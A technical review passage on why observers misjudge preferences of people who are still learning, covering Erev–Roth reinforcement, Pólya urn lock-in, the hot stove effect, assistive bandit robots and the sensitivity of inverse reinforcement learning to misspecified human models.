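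For the listener, every long-run share of jazz is therefore equally likely. Half of such listeners settle at a split of 75/25 or more uneven, in either direction, and for each of them the observer infers a gap of at least ln 3/β, or about 1.10/β. Short records are no better, because after 100 plays every count of jazz plays from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101.

Larger payoffs make the error worse, because the first few albums then outweigh the starting propensities.

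| Starting propensity of each genre | Payoff of every album | Listeners who settle beyond 75/25 | Listeners who settle beyond 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 41% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 81% |

Only the ratio of starting propensity to payoff matters. In their simulations, Roth and Erev set each player's starting propensities to sum to 10, about the size of the payoffs. With two options, that is close to the third row. At a 90/10 split, the inferred gap is 2.20/β.

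More data doesn't help. If the listener has settled at 75/25, then after 10,000 plays the observer's estimate is 1.10/β with a standard error of only 0.02/β. The estimate measures how the listener now chooses very well, but those probabilities result from which albums the listener happened to play in the first week or two.

Variation in album quality doesn't help much either. Suppose that each album is worth either 10 points or nothing, with the same odds in both genres. Worthless albums leave the propensities unchanged, so they slow the process down, but the long-run shares still have the same Beta distribution as if every album were worth 10. May and Flournoy note that for most other payoff distributions, the exact distribution of the limit is unknown.

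### Identical learners, or people with different tastes?

When all payoffs are equal, an observer cannot catch the mistake by looking at the order of the plays or by comparing many listeners.

The chance of playing jazz, jazz and then folk is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of playing folk first and then jazz twice is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. Any records with the same counts have the same probability, whatever the order, so statisticians call the plays exchangeable. This holds even though each play depends on all the earlier ones, because reordering the plays only reorders the numerators and leaves the denominators unchanged.

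Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-way choices has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a probability at random once and then making every choice independently with that probability. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) applies the theorem to the urn and finds that the random probability has the Beta distribution given above.

A softmax chooser with fixed rewards is equivalent to someone who makes every choice independently with the same probability. Suppose everyone in one group of listeners enjoys the genres equally and follows the Erev–Roth rule with propensities and payoffs of 1. In a second group, nobody learns, but tastes differ, and the reward gaps follow a logistic distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.81/β. The two groups' play records have exactly the same distribution, so no statistical test on the choices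 can distinguish them, however many listeners there are and however long they listen.

The equivalence holds only if the observer does not interfere with the choices. In both groups, listeners who begin with jazz later play it two-thirds of the time on average. This is because the first album made the learners more likely to choose jazz again, while in the other group people who like jazz are more likely to begin with it. If the service picked everyone's first album by coin toss, the learners' later plays would still depend on that album, but the others' would not. A record of payoffs could also help tell the groups apart, since someone with fixed tastes and nothing left to learn does not play more of a genre after hearing a good album in it.

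It also matters that the payoffs are exactly equal. When some albums are better than others, the order of the plays carries a little information, because a payoff counts for more if it comes early. Forgetting has a similar effect. An observer could detect such departures in principle, but not from the counts alone.

The problem can persist in richer settings, where each choice leads to a new situation. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (Michel, 2023) reviews results on a walker who moves around a network and prefers links already used. Each crossing adds a constant to the link's weight. On any finite network, this walk has the same distribution as one whose transition probabilities are drawn at random at the start and then stay fixed. If a listener moves between the pages of a music service in this way, an observer will find a stationary policy, although the listener has none. This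 equivalence does not hold if visits strengthen the pages instead of the links. In that case, a walker on an endless line of pages ends up moving among just five of them.

### A gap that grows with the record

Now let one genre be better. Its albums pay u₁ and those of the other pay u₂, with u₁ greater than u₂. If S is the sum of the propensities, the listener picks the better genre with probability q₁/S, so q₁ grows by u₁q₁/S per round on average. That is a proportional growth rate of u₁/S. The propensity of the worse genre grows at the rate u₂/S. The logarithm of q₂ therefore rises u₂/u₁ times as fast as the logarithm of q₁. Once the better genre accounts for nearly all plays, q₁ is close to u₁t after t rounds, and

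ln(q₁/q₂) ≈ (1 − u₂/u₁) ln t + C.

The left side is the log-odds of the next choice, which the static observer takes to be β times the reward gap. C is a random constant that depends mostly on the early choices.

May and Flournoy prove that the number of times the worse option comes up grows in proportion to t raised to the power u₂/u₁, multiplied by a random factor that is always positive and finite. The logarithm of the ratio of play counts therefore has the same slope, so the observer makes the same error whether they use the latest plays or the whole record. The result also holds when payoffs vary from round to round, with u₁ and u₂ as the average payoffs. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the convergence rates to more than two options.

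The preference gap inferred from an Erev–Roth chooser keeps changing as the record gets longer, whereas the estimate for a true softmax chooser converges to a fixed value. If the better genre gives a reward of 2 and the worse one gives 1, the inferred gap rises by about 2.30/β between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth choice. Two observers who watched the same listener for different lengths of time would therefore disagree about how much the listener likes each genre, even though each estimate would have a small standard error.

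The slope also depends on the ratio of the payoffs, not their difference. With payoffs of 102 and 101, the better genre is still worth exactly one point more, but the inferred gap rises by only about 0.045/β over the same period. That is too small to notice, since the standard error from 100 plays at an even split is 0.2/β. In the long run, the listener needs about 81 times as many plays to multiply the odds in favour of the better genre by nine if the payoffs are 2 and 1, and about 10⁹⁷ times as many if they are 102 and 101.

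The random constant can be large enough to reverse the ranking. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and starting propensities of 1, about 15 per cent of listeners have played the worse genre more often than the better one after 100 choices, so the observer wrongly infers that they prefer it. After 10,000 choices, the share is below 2 per cent.

With payoffs of 102 and 101, listeners usually keep playing whichever genre they pick first. If a listener picks the worse genre first, its propensity jumps from 1 to 102 while the better genre's stays at 1, so the better genre has a 1/103 chance on the next play. About 95 per cent of listeners who start this way play only the worse genre for the first hundred albums, and almost the same share of those who start with the better genre play only that one. For counts of 100 to 0, the observer's formula gives an infinite gap between two genres whose payoffs differ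 by about 1 per cent.

### Where the scale of enjoyment starts

So far the listener has counted enjoyment from zero. If the person instead measures each payoff from the lowest one possible, as in the version of the rule that can handle losses, the calculation is the same but with the minimum subtracted. The slope becomes

1 − (u₂ − x_min)/(u₁ − x_min).

Suppose no album on the service could be worth less than 100 points. The rule subtracts this minimum, so payoffs of 102 and 101 count as 2 and 1, and the inferred gap again rises by 2.30/β between choices 100 and 10,000. If the worse genre always gives the minimum, playing it adds nothing to its propensity. The log-odds of the next choice then rise by 4.61 over the same period, which is the fastest rise possible under this rule.

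This removes the dependence on the overall level of payoffs, but the observer now needs to know the lowest payoff the listener could have received. Suppose the service adds a genre that the listener would hate, worth 0 points, and this lowers the listener's minimum from 100 to 0. The rise in the inferred gap between the other two genres then drops from 2.30/β to 0.045/β, even if nobody ever plays the new genre. With a softmax chooser, adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two.

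The false gap between equally good genres can also disappear. If every album is worth the same and nothing worse is possible, every payoff counts as zero, so the propensities never change, the listener stays at 50/50, and the static observer is right. But an unpleasant alternative, such as a broken track that occasionally plays noise, would be enough to restore the Pólya urn dynamics. Erev and colleagues found that neither version of the arithmetic fits people well, so an observer can't simply choose one and subtract accordingly.

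### Whether the better option wins in the end

The growing gaps at least grow in the right direction. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Beggs (2005), *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, with showing that a single person who follows the basic rule cannot converge to an inferior option. Hopkins and Posch prove a more general result that also covers games. Several economists had published the conclusion earlier, but their proofs relied on theorems that don't apply when the probability of an option approaches zero. Statisticians working on clinical trials had reached it independently in 1998 by another method.

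The proof turns on how slowly a neglected option fades. Suppose no album is worth more than M points and the better genre starts with a propensity of q out of a total of Q. After n rounds, even if the listener has never played it, its chance is at least

q / (Q + nM).

These chances shrink roughly like 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so the listener will keep returning to the better genre forever. Each time, it gives a larger reward than the other genre would have, and Hopkins and Posch show that this advantage keeps the probability of choosing it from falling to zero.

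An observer who could wait forever would thus rank the genres correctly. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, though, and the 10⁹⁷ in the previous example shows that the wait can be too long to be useful when payoffs are close together. The theorem also holds only if the step size, meaning how far a single payoff can move the probabilities, shrinks at just the right rate.

The economist Brian Arthur proposed a variant that resets the total propensity after n rounds to Cn, for some constant C, without changing each genre's share. If the listener keeps playing a genre worth u points, the chance of choosing the neglected genre falls roughly as n^(−u/C). When C is smaller than u, these chances have a finite sum, and the listener may never return to that genre. In the basic rule, the total grows by u each round, which corresponds to C = u, the borderline case where the sum is still infinite.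 Hopkins and Posch cite a proof that, in a simple game with payoffs of 1 and 2, Arthur's variant can settle permanently on the wrong choice if C is less than 1, and that this cannot happen if C is larger than every payoff.

With a constant step size, permanent lock-in is easy to produce. Lock-in means settling on an option because of early outcomes, whatever its payoff. Suppose that the listener starts at 50/50 and every album of the worse genre halves the chance of the better one. The probability of never playing the better genre at all is

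1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …,

which comes to 0.29. Arthur showed in 1993 that a constant step size gives every inferior option some chance of becoming permanent.

Forgetting makes the step size roughly constant once the total propensity has levelled off. Then, in each round that the listener does not play a genre, its probability of being chosen falls by a fraction φ. With φ = 0.1, a genre whose probability has fallen to 5 per cent has only about a 40 per cent chance of ever being played again.

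The cutoff that Roth and Erev tried is harsher, and with large payoffs a single play can trigger it. In the example with payoffs of 102 and 101, playing the worse genre first lowers the probability of choosing the better one to 1/103. That is below the threshold of 0.01, so the better genre is removed for good. This would happen to half of all listeners after one album.

Experimentation has the opposite effect and slowly removes even the false gap between equally good genres. If a fraction ε of each payoff goes to the other genre and nothing is forgotten, the distance from 50/50 shrinks on average in proportion to t^(−2ε), where t is the number of plays. For ε = 0.05, a listener who is at 80/20 after 100 plays will be at about 69/31 after 10,000.

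When one genre is better, experimentation makes the inferred gap stop growing, but the value at which it stops depends on ε. Suppose folk albums are worth 6 and jazz albums 4 to each of two listeners. With ε = 0.05, the first listener's share of folk settles at about 87 per cent, and the observer infers a gap of 1.86/β. With ε = 0.2, the second listener's share settles at 63 per cent, and the inferred gap is 0.54/β. The observer would conclude that the first listener cares more than three times as much about the difference between the genres as the second, when the two differ only in how much success with one genre also reinforces choosing the other.

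### Bad luck that looks like caution

Besides misjudging how much the listener likes each genre, the observer can misjudge the listener's attitude to risk if payoffs vary.

Suppose folk albums are always worth 5 points, while jazz albums are worth 10 or 0 with equal odds, so both genres average 5. A listener who tries each genre once and then plays whichever has the higher average so far will stop playing jazz as soon as the 0s outnumber the 10s, which may happen on the first album. With even odds, this eventually happens to every listener. After that, they get no new evidence about jazz, so its low average never improves.

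The same thing happens when the risky genre is better. If 60 per cent of jazz albums are good, jazz is worth 6 points on average and folk is still worth 5, yet two-thirds of these listeners eventually give up jazz for good. Listeners who overestimate jazz keep playing it and correct their mistake, but those who underestimate it stop playing it and so don't find out that they were wrong.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, not even a cold one (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). Denrell and March argue that people usually attribute this avoidance to a trait, such as risk aversion or an unwillingness to change, when learning alone could produce it. The static observer, who knows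 the odds and sees the listener choose a sure 5 over a gamble worth 6 on average, will likewise conclude that the listener dislikes risk.

Denrell and March find the same bias against new alternatives that look worse at first than they are. A listener might drop free jazz after two baffling albums, and the observer would infer a dislike of novelty. Learning more slowly, or with a less reliable memory, weakens the bias but also makes people persist longer with poor options.

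The basic Erev–Roth rule favours safe options, even though it tracks no average payoff and a dud leaves an option's propensity unchanged. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, prove that the rule tends to raise the probability of the safest option when average payoffs are equal. This happens because a payoff also increases the total in the denominator, so doubling the payoff less than doubles its effect on the probability. With both propensities at 5, a folk album raises the chance of folk from 50 to 67 per cent. A jazz album either leaves the chance of jazz at 50 per cent or raises it to 75, for an average of 62.5. Over one round, the expected chance of jazz falls from 50 to 47.9 per cent.

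The slippage soon fades, because each payoff matters less as the total grows. Oyarzun and Sarin note that the rule may become insensitive to risk in the long run, but by then the shares already reflect the early tilt. In this example, 58 per cent of listeners end up playing folk more than jazz. About 23 per cent play folk at least nine times out of ten, and only 10 per cent favour jazz that strongly. An observer would report that most listeners are cautious and a minority love risk, although they all follow the same rule and get the same average enjoyment from both genres.

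In the simulations in *Learning to deal with risk* (Burgos, 2002), Roth–Erev learners also made risk-averse choices on average, more so for gains than for losses, and especially when one option was a certainty. But Oyarzun and Sarin also examine an older reinforcement rule, in which a payoff changes the probability of the chosen option in strict proportion to the payoff's size, and find no expected shift toward or away from risk. The risk attitude that an observer infers may therefore be a property of the person's learning rule.

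Inferring that a person is risk-averse can still help predict their choices as long as they keep learning from the same options. Oyarzun and Sarin show that some slow learning rules lead, with high probability, to the choice a risk-averse person who knew all the odds would make. The prediction could fail if someone told the person the odds, because a risk-averse person would still refuse the gamble, while a learner put off by bad results might take it.

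The bias can appear even when a listener chooses a disappointing genre less often without abandoning it. Denrell extends the argument to this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners who use the softmax formula become too cautious when they weight recent payoffs heavily, nearly always pick the option that seems best, or both. Learners with a small β, who keep trying every option, largely avoid this.

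The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If jazz albums are worth 6 points nine times out of ten and −4 otherwise, the average is again 5. After one album of each genre, 90 per cent of listeners will think jazz is better. An observer who sees only a few of their choices would mistake them for people who like risk.

The strength of the hot stove effect in real people is less certain. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which an option's payoff prospects changed over time. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, as the effect requires, but the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. When payoff prospects change, a bad result soon goes out of date and people have a reason to try the option again, so the effect could still occur where the odds stay fixed. Even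 so, these results mean that an observer cannot correct for the effect by assuming that everyone who looks cautious has just been unlucky.

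## The cost of treating a learner as an expert

A static observer can attribute a strong preference to an Erev–Roth listener who has none. How much harm that mistake does depends on what the observer does with the inference, and may also depend on the rule by which the person learns. Two sets of simulations, from 2019 and 2020, measured the harm for several rules, including the harm to a person whom a robot is trying to help. Both used artificial learners, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Few studies have followed. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to inferring payoffs from bandit choices than to designing good strategies for bandits.

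### A robot that sees requests but not rewards

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines two problems. In one, the inverse bandit, an observer watches a person play a multi-armed bandit and tries to infer the payoffs using only the person's choices.

In the assistive bandit, the observer is a robot that acts on its inference. Each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot chooses that option or another. The person then sees the robot's choice and receives the payoff. Similarly, a music service might get a request for jazz and play a folk album instead. It could learn only from later requests whether the listener enjoyed the album.

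A robot can easily help an expert who occasionally makes mistakes. It can choose whatever the person has requested most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If a listener asks for the better of two genres 80 per cent of the time, their formula limits the loss to 1/(√0.8 − √0.2)², or five times the difference in value between the genres. But when someone has to discover the payoffs for themselves, their expected loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even with the best strategies.

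The simulations had four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid either 1 point or nothing, with a fixed probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Always picking the best option would earn 40 points on average, and picking at random would earn 25. The simulated people followed five learning rules:

- The ε-greedy learner picks the option with the best average so far, except in 10 per cent of rounds, when it picks at random.
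- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a choice that paid and switches at random after one that didn't.
- Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the payoffs so far.
- The upper-credible-limit learner favours options that could still turn out to be good, with some softmax noise. Psychologists have used it as a model of people.
- The Gittins learner follows a strategy that is optimal for someone who cares somewhat less about later payoffs.

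For comparison, a near-expert knew all the payoff probabilities and chose at random in only 10 per cent of rounds.

In the first test, the observer began with a prior that treated all payoff probabilities as equally likely, then updated it after seeing five choices. The first two columns of figures below show the probability density the observer then gave to the true values, divided by the prior density. A figure below 1 means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices. The last two columns show how many points a robot's help added over 50 rounds.

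| Simulated person | Inference, right model | Inference, near-expert model | Help, right model | Help, near-expert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1.6 | 0.8 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.6 | 1.1 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.0 | 0.7 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | 2.6 | 1.2 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Near-expert | 4.7 | – | +1.46 | – |

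For three of the five learners, the observer did worse by assuming a near-expert than by keeping the prior. The right model was always better, but for two of those three it was barely better than the prior, because those two learners' first five choices reveal very little.

Chan and colleagues tested assistance by training a neural network to help each kind of person and then pairing it with every other kind. Networks trained with near-experts left four of the five learners worse off than playing alone. The ε-greedy learner lost 3.95 points, about a quarter of the difference between random and perfect play.

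The upper-credible-limit learner is an exception. Inference about its payoffs was the worst under the wrong model, yet it still gained 1.28 points from the robot's help. One possible reason is that this learner's choices are noisy, and a robot trained to correct an expert's slips will also filter out some of a learner's noise. A robot also doesn't need good estimates of all four payoffs to be useful if it can identify the best option. The Gittins learner is a different kind of exception, because even a robot with the right model made it slightly worse off. It already plays almost as well as possible, and the trained robot was only approximately optimal.

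A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner can also do harm. The ε-greedy learner benefited only from the robot trained for it, although every robot trained for some kind of learner did less harm than the one trained for a near-expert. The robot trained for ε-greedy learners was the most versatile and helped all four imperfect learners.

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from the right model, even though it is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. When payoffs are 1 or 0, the learner's next request shows whether the last choice returned 1 or 0. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can then do as well as if it had seen the payoffs itself. In the simulations, the learner and robot together finished an average of 3.5 points short of always picking the best option, almost as good as the best learner playing alone, which finished 3.2 points short.

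A later simulation found a smaller benefit from knowing how the person chooses. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a robot an exact model of a risk-averse learner's bias and let it see which type of reward arrived each time. The robot's help raised the average return over 300 rounds from 82.0 to 84.1 when the risky option was better, but the difference was not statistically significant. An unbiased learner earned 100.4. The help slightly reduced the return when the safe option was better.

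### How the robot and the learner get stuck

A robot that copies the most frequent request will eventually serve an expert perfectly, but it can settle permanently on the wrong option with a learner. In the earlier example, folk is always worth 5 points to the listener, while jazz is worth 10 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. This time the listener already knows what folk is worth, so they start with jazz and keep requesting it as long as its average so far is at least 5. The service plays whichever genre they have requested more often and grants the latest request if there is a tie.

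The first jazz album is a dud four times out of ten. The listener then asks for folk, so each genre has one request and the service plays folk. The listener never hears jazz again, so its average stays at zero and they always ask for folk. Each request increases folk's lead, so the service always plays it.

Chan and colleagues prove the general result in the same two steps. First, once the learner requests the option with the known value and the robot chooses it in the same round, both repeat this in every later round. Second, this happens with positive probability when the other option is better. The average loss per round therefore does not fall to zero.

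In this example, about half of listeners end up with folk forever, compared with two-thirds without the service, so copying the most frequent request helps a little. A listener who has asked for jazz many times and then switches to folk will keep getting jazz for a while, and a few good albums may change their mind. But the service can't distinguish listeners who have learned what they like from those who had bad luck early on.

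The service could avoid the trap by occasionally playing each genre regardless of the requests, at a rate that falls over time but never reaches zero. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who most often requests the option with the best average so far. Their trained robots learned a similar strategy in a version of the game where the robot decides each round whether to choose or to let the person choose. Robots trained with learners first tried out the options on the person's behalf, then let the person choose for a few rounds, and finally stuck with what the person seemed to prefer. Robots trained with near-experts skipped the first stage.

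### What a change in behaviour reveals

Giles and Chan studied tasks in which an action can lead to a new situation, such as moving around a grid. Their observer sees where the learner goes, so it can calculate, for each candidate reward function, the rewards the learner would have received and how the learner's estimates would have changed.

The main test used a five-by-five grid with a hole and two goals, each worth 0 to 4 points. This gave 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 per cent. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action, and chose between actions by the softmax formula with β = 2. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook the learner for a softmax expert gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above the prior 4 per cent.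 An observer who mistook an expert for a learner did about as badly.

The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, and inference improved as the learner's behaviour stabilised. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. Practice helps if the person ends up with the right behaviour, but discarding the first month of plays would not help if the listener had already locked in to one genre.

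But when the observer has the right model, a learner can reveal more than an expert. In Giles and Chan's smallest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but each gives the other fruit with probability ε. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 2. If ε is 0.1, a single choice by an expert shifts the observer's odds by a factor of about 25. If ε is 0.4, the factor is only 2.2, because the button has little effect on which fruit the person gets. If ε is 0.5, the buttons are equivalent and the observer learns nothing from the expert's choices.

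A learner who has never seen the buttons also reveals nothing by their first choice. If the button they press produces an apple, someone who prefers apples will press it again with probability 0.88, and someone who prefers bananas with probability 0.12. The second choice therefore shifts the odds between the two preferences by a factor of about 7.4, whatever the value of ε. The learner's reaction to the fruit is evidence of which one they like, even if the buttons are equivalent.

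The same effect can resolve ambiguities that no amount of data from an expert could. Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so a softmax expert would behave identically under all of them. Observing the expert left the probability of the true one at 25 per cent, while observing a learner with β = 5 brought it close to 100 per cent within 500 demonstrations. An expert responds only to the difference between the actions' rewards, but a learner's estimates start at zero. To the learner, an action that has given a reward of 10 therefore looks better than an untried one, and an action that has given −10 looks worse, even if the untried action would give the same reward.

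An expert is sometimes more informative than a learner, as in the grid with β = 10. In small, randomly generated environments, each demonstration by a learner was less informative than one by an expert, but a full set of 200 by a learner was more informative than a full set by an expert. Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering the question of what the best behaviour is, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

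The observer's model of learning does not have to be perfect. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, from 0 to 1, that sets how much the learner relies on the rewards it later receives rather than on its current estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest mismatches were as harmful as assuming an expert. This was a fairly mild test, though, because the observer still knew β, the starting estimates and how quickly the learner updated them.

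*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) found similar robustness in simulations of a bandit with four options. The error remained limited when the observer inferred the learner's payoff estimates from its choice probabilities with a slightly wrong formula. But the observer had the exact choice probabilities and was trying to recover only those estimates, which may differ from the true payoffs.

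### Other mistakes that reveal preferences

Other departures from expert behaviour, besides learning, can also help an observer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over random events. Every bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality, provided the observer knew the bias.

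In one example, a driver merges into traffic while an observer considers four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing and gives the true one a probability of about 25 per cent. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. Watching this driver raises the probability to about 50 per cent, because the driver's mistake depends on how much they value speed.

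An observer who doesn't know about the bias gets no such benefit and, as in the bandit experiments, could do worse by wrongly assuming a softmax expert than by relying on the prior. The difference between the right and wrong models was also much larger than the differences between biases. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its strength. For example, an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted, but not how far ahead they planned, usually did better than one who assumed a softmax expert.

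Learning differs from these biases because a learner's behaviour changes over time. A short-sighted driver is equally short-sighted on every trip, but whether a listener requests jazz again depends on how much they liked the first album. To use that information, an observer has to account for both the order of the choices and the person's learning rule.

### Which errors stay small

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human choice, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. That depends on the type of error and on how one measures the result.

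Misjudging β only rescales the inferred rewards, and some of the person's mistakes also have a limited effect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person is slightly wrong about the goal but otherwise behaves like a softmax expert, the extra loss is no greater than the loss from the person's mistake. That loss is small for a practised driver but may be large for a beginner.

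The softmax model can still identify the best behaviour of anyone who does the best thing most often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that the older assumption, that people always choose optimally, tolerates no error. If a listener plays jazz 80 per cent of the time and folk 20 per cent, an observer who believes that they always choose the best option must conclude that the two genres are equally good.

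Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the size of the error in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, starting with a worst case. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person's behaviour can almost match the observer's model of them and still lead the observer to a completely wrong reward function. In their proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

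They then prove a more reassuring result. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ the observer's estimates. Under certain conditions,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the observer's model predicts the person's choices than a perfect model would when both use the true rewards. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the assumed rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. If c is not too small, improving the model of the person gradually reduces the largest possible error in the inferred rewards.

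Hong and colleagues tested this with Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. In one test, the players were partly trained programs, and the error in the inferred position rose steadily with the error in the observer's model of the player. This is the closest the study comes to observing a learner, but each program's behaviour was fixed at one stage of training, so the observer was watching a consistent beginner rather than one who was improving. In another test, the researchers modelled human play from the flights of ten people, who often crashed before travelling far enough sideways. The observer located the pad more accurately when its model was closer to this human model.

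Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. For the softmax model, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward function by a distance of almost 1.

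This can happen when preferences are weak. A listener who prefers jazz by 0.02/β plays it 50.5 per cent of the time, and one who prefers folk by the same amount plays jazz 49.5 per cent of the time, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the ranking. Either listener would lose very little enjoyment from the mistake, but the measure ignores the strength of preferences and counts the two preferences as complete opposites.

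Errors about the discount are harder to dismiss. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if the bonuses use the person's own discount. If the listener's discount is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.89, the bonus is off by 10 points every time the listener opens a page with a potential of 1,000. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest mistake about the discount, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a nearly unrelated reward function.

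Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that in their simulated grids, small errors in the discount caused small errors in the reward. They avoid the worst cases by assuming that rewards are limited in size and that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption is false in most real tasks and that the conditions behind the bound are hard to check. They accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove some of the worst cases, but the observer would need to be sure that the remaining set still included the true one.

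The error in the model may not be small when the person is still learning. For example, the listener who enjoys both genres equally has settled on playing one of them 75 per cent of the time. An observer who knew the true rewards and used the softmax formula would predict an even split, which gives D = 0.13. With β = 1 and gaps of up to 1.10, c is about 0.19, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 1.4. The observer infers a gap of 1.10 when the true gap is zero, a squared error of 1.21, which is within the bound but close to its limit.

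## Recovering payoffs by modelling how the person learns

A static observer misjudges an Erev–Roth listener by assuming that what the listener hears doesn't affect what they play next. An observer who knows the rule can do better by calculating how probable the recorded plays would be under each guess about what jazz and folk are worth, and favouring the guesses that make those plays more probable.

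### The likelihood of an Erev–Roth record

If every album in a genre gives the same payoff, the observer can reconstruct the propensities from the choices alone. Let q_k be the starting propensity of option k, u_k its payoff, and n_k(t) the number of times the person picked it before round t. Its propensity in round t is then q_k + u_k n_k(t). If c is the option the person picked in round t, the probability of the whole record is the product over all rounds of

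[q_c + u_c n_c(t)] / Σ [q_j + u_j n_j(t)],

where the sum runs over all the options j.

Suppose a listener with starting propensities of 5 plays jazz twice and then folk twice. The observer compares the guess that folk is the better genre with the guess that jazz is.

| Round | Choice | Probability if jazz pays 4 and folk 6 | Probability if jazz pays 6 and folk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jazz | 5/10 | 5/10 |
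| 2 | jazz | 9/14 | 11/16 |
| 3 | folk | 5/18 | 5/22 |
| 4 | folk | 11/24 | 9/26 |
| Whole record | | 0.041 | 0.027 |

The listener's sequence of plays is about 1.5 times as probable if folk is better than if jazz is better. A static observer would count two plays of each genre and infer no preference. The order matters because the listener went back to folk while jazz was ahead, which is less surprising if each jazz album had added little to jazz's lead. If the listener had played folk twice and then jazz twice, the same odds would favour jazz.

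Starting propensities of 50 and payoffs of 40 and 60 would give exactly the same probabilities, so the observer can recover the ratios between these values but not their unit. In this example, a folk album is worth 1.5 times as much as a jazz album and 1.2 times as much as a starting propensity. The observer can also recover the payoffs' zero point, which is impossible with softmax choices, because adding a constant to both payoffs changes how an Erev–Roth listener learns.

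The calculation becomes simpler in a long record. Once the starting propensities hardly matter, the log-odds of playing jazz next are about

ln(n_jazz / n_folk) + ln(u_jazz / u_folk).

The first term reflects only what the listener has already played, but a static observer treats it as a preference. Only the second term depends on the payoffs. For the listener who enjoys both genres equally but has settled at 75/25, the static observer infers a gap of 1.10/β after 10,000 plays. An observer who uses the rule estimates the second term at about zero, with a standard error of 0.02, and correctly concludes that the two payoffs are within about 5 per cent of each other.

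The number of plays needed depends on how close the payoffs are. When plays are split almost evenly between the two genres, about 100 are enough to tell payoffs of 6 and 4 apart, but telling 102 from 101 takes about 165,000. If one genre dominates, nearly all the information comes from plays of the other, so a listener who has played only jazz reveals almost nothing about folk.

The starting propensities are harder to recover. They affect choices only while the counts are small, so even an endless record from one listener contains limited information about them. The observer can learn from that record that folk is worth 1.5 times as much as jazz, but would need records from many similar listeners to learn how large either payoff is compared with a starting propensity.

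### Seeing the feedback, or changing it

If albums within a genre differ and the observer can't see how good each one was, they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose every album is worth either 10 points or nothing. After 50 plays of each genre, each propensity could have any of 51 values, so the observer has to track the probabilities of 2,601 combinations. This is easy for a computer, but the extra uncertainty makes the estimates less precise.

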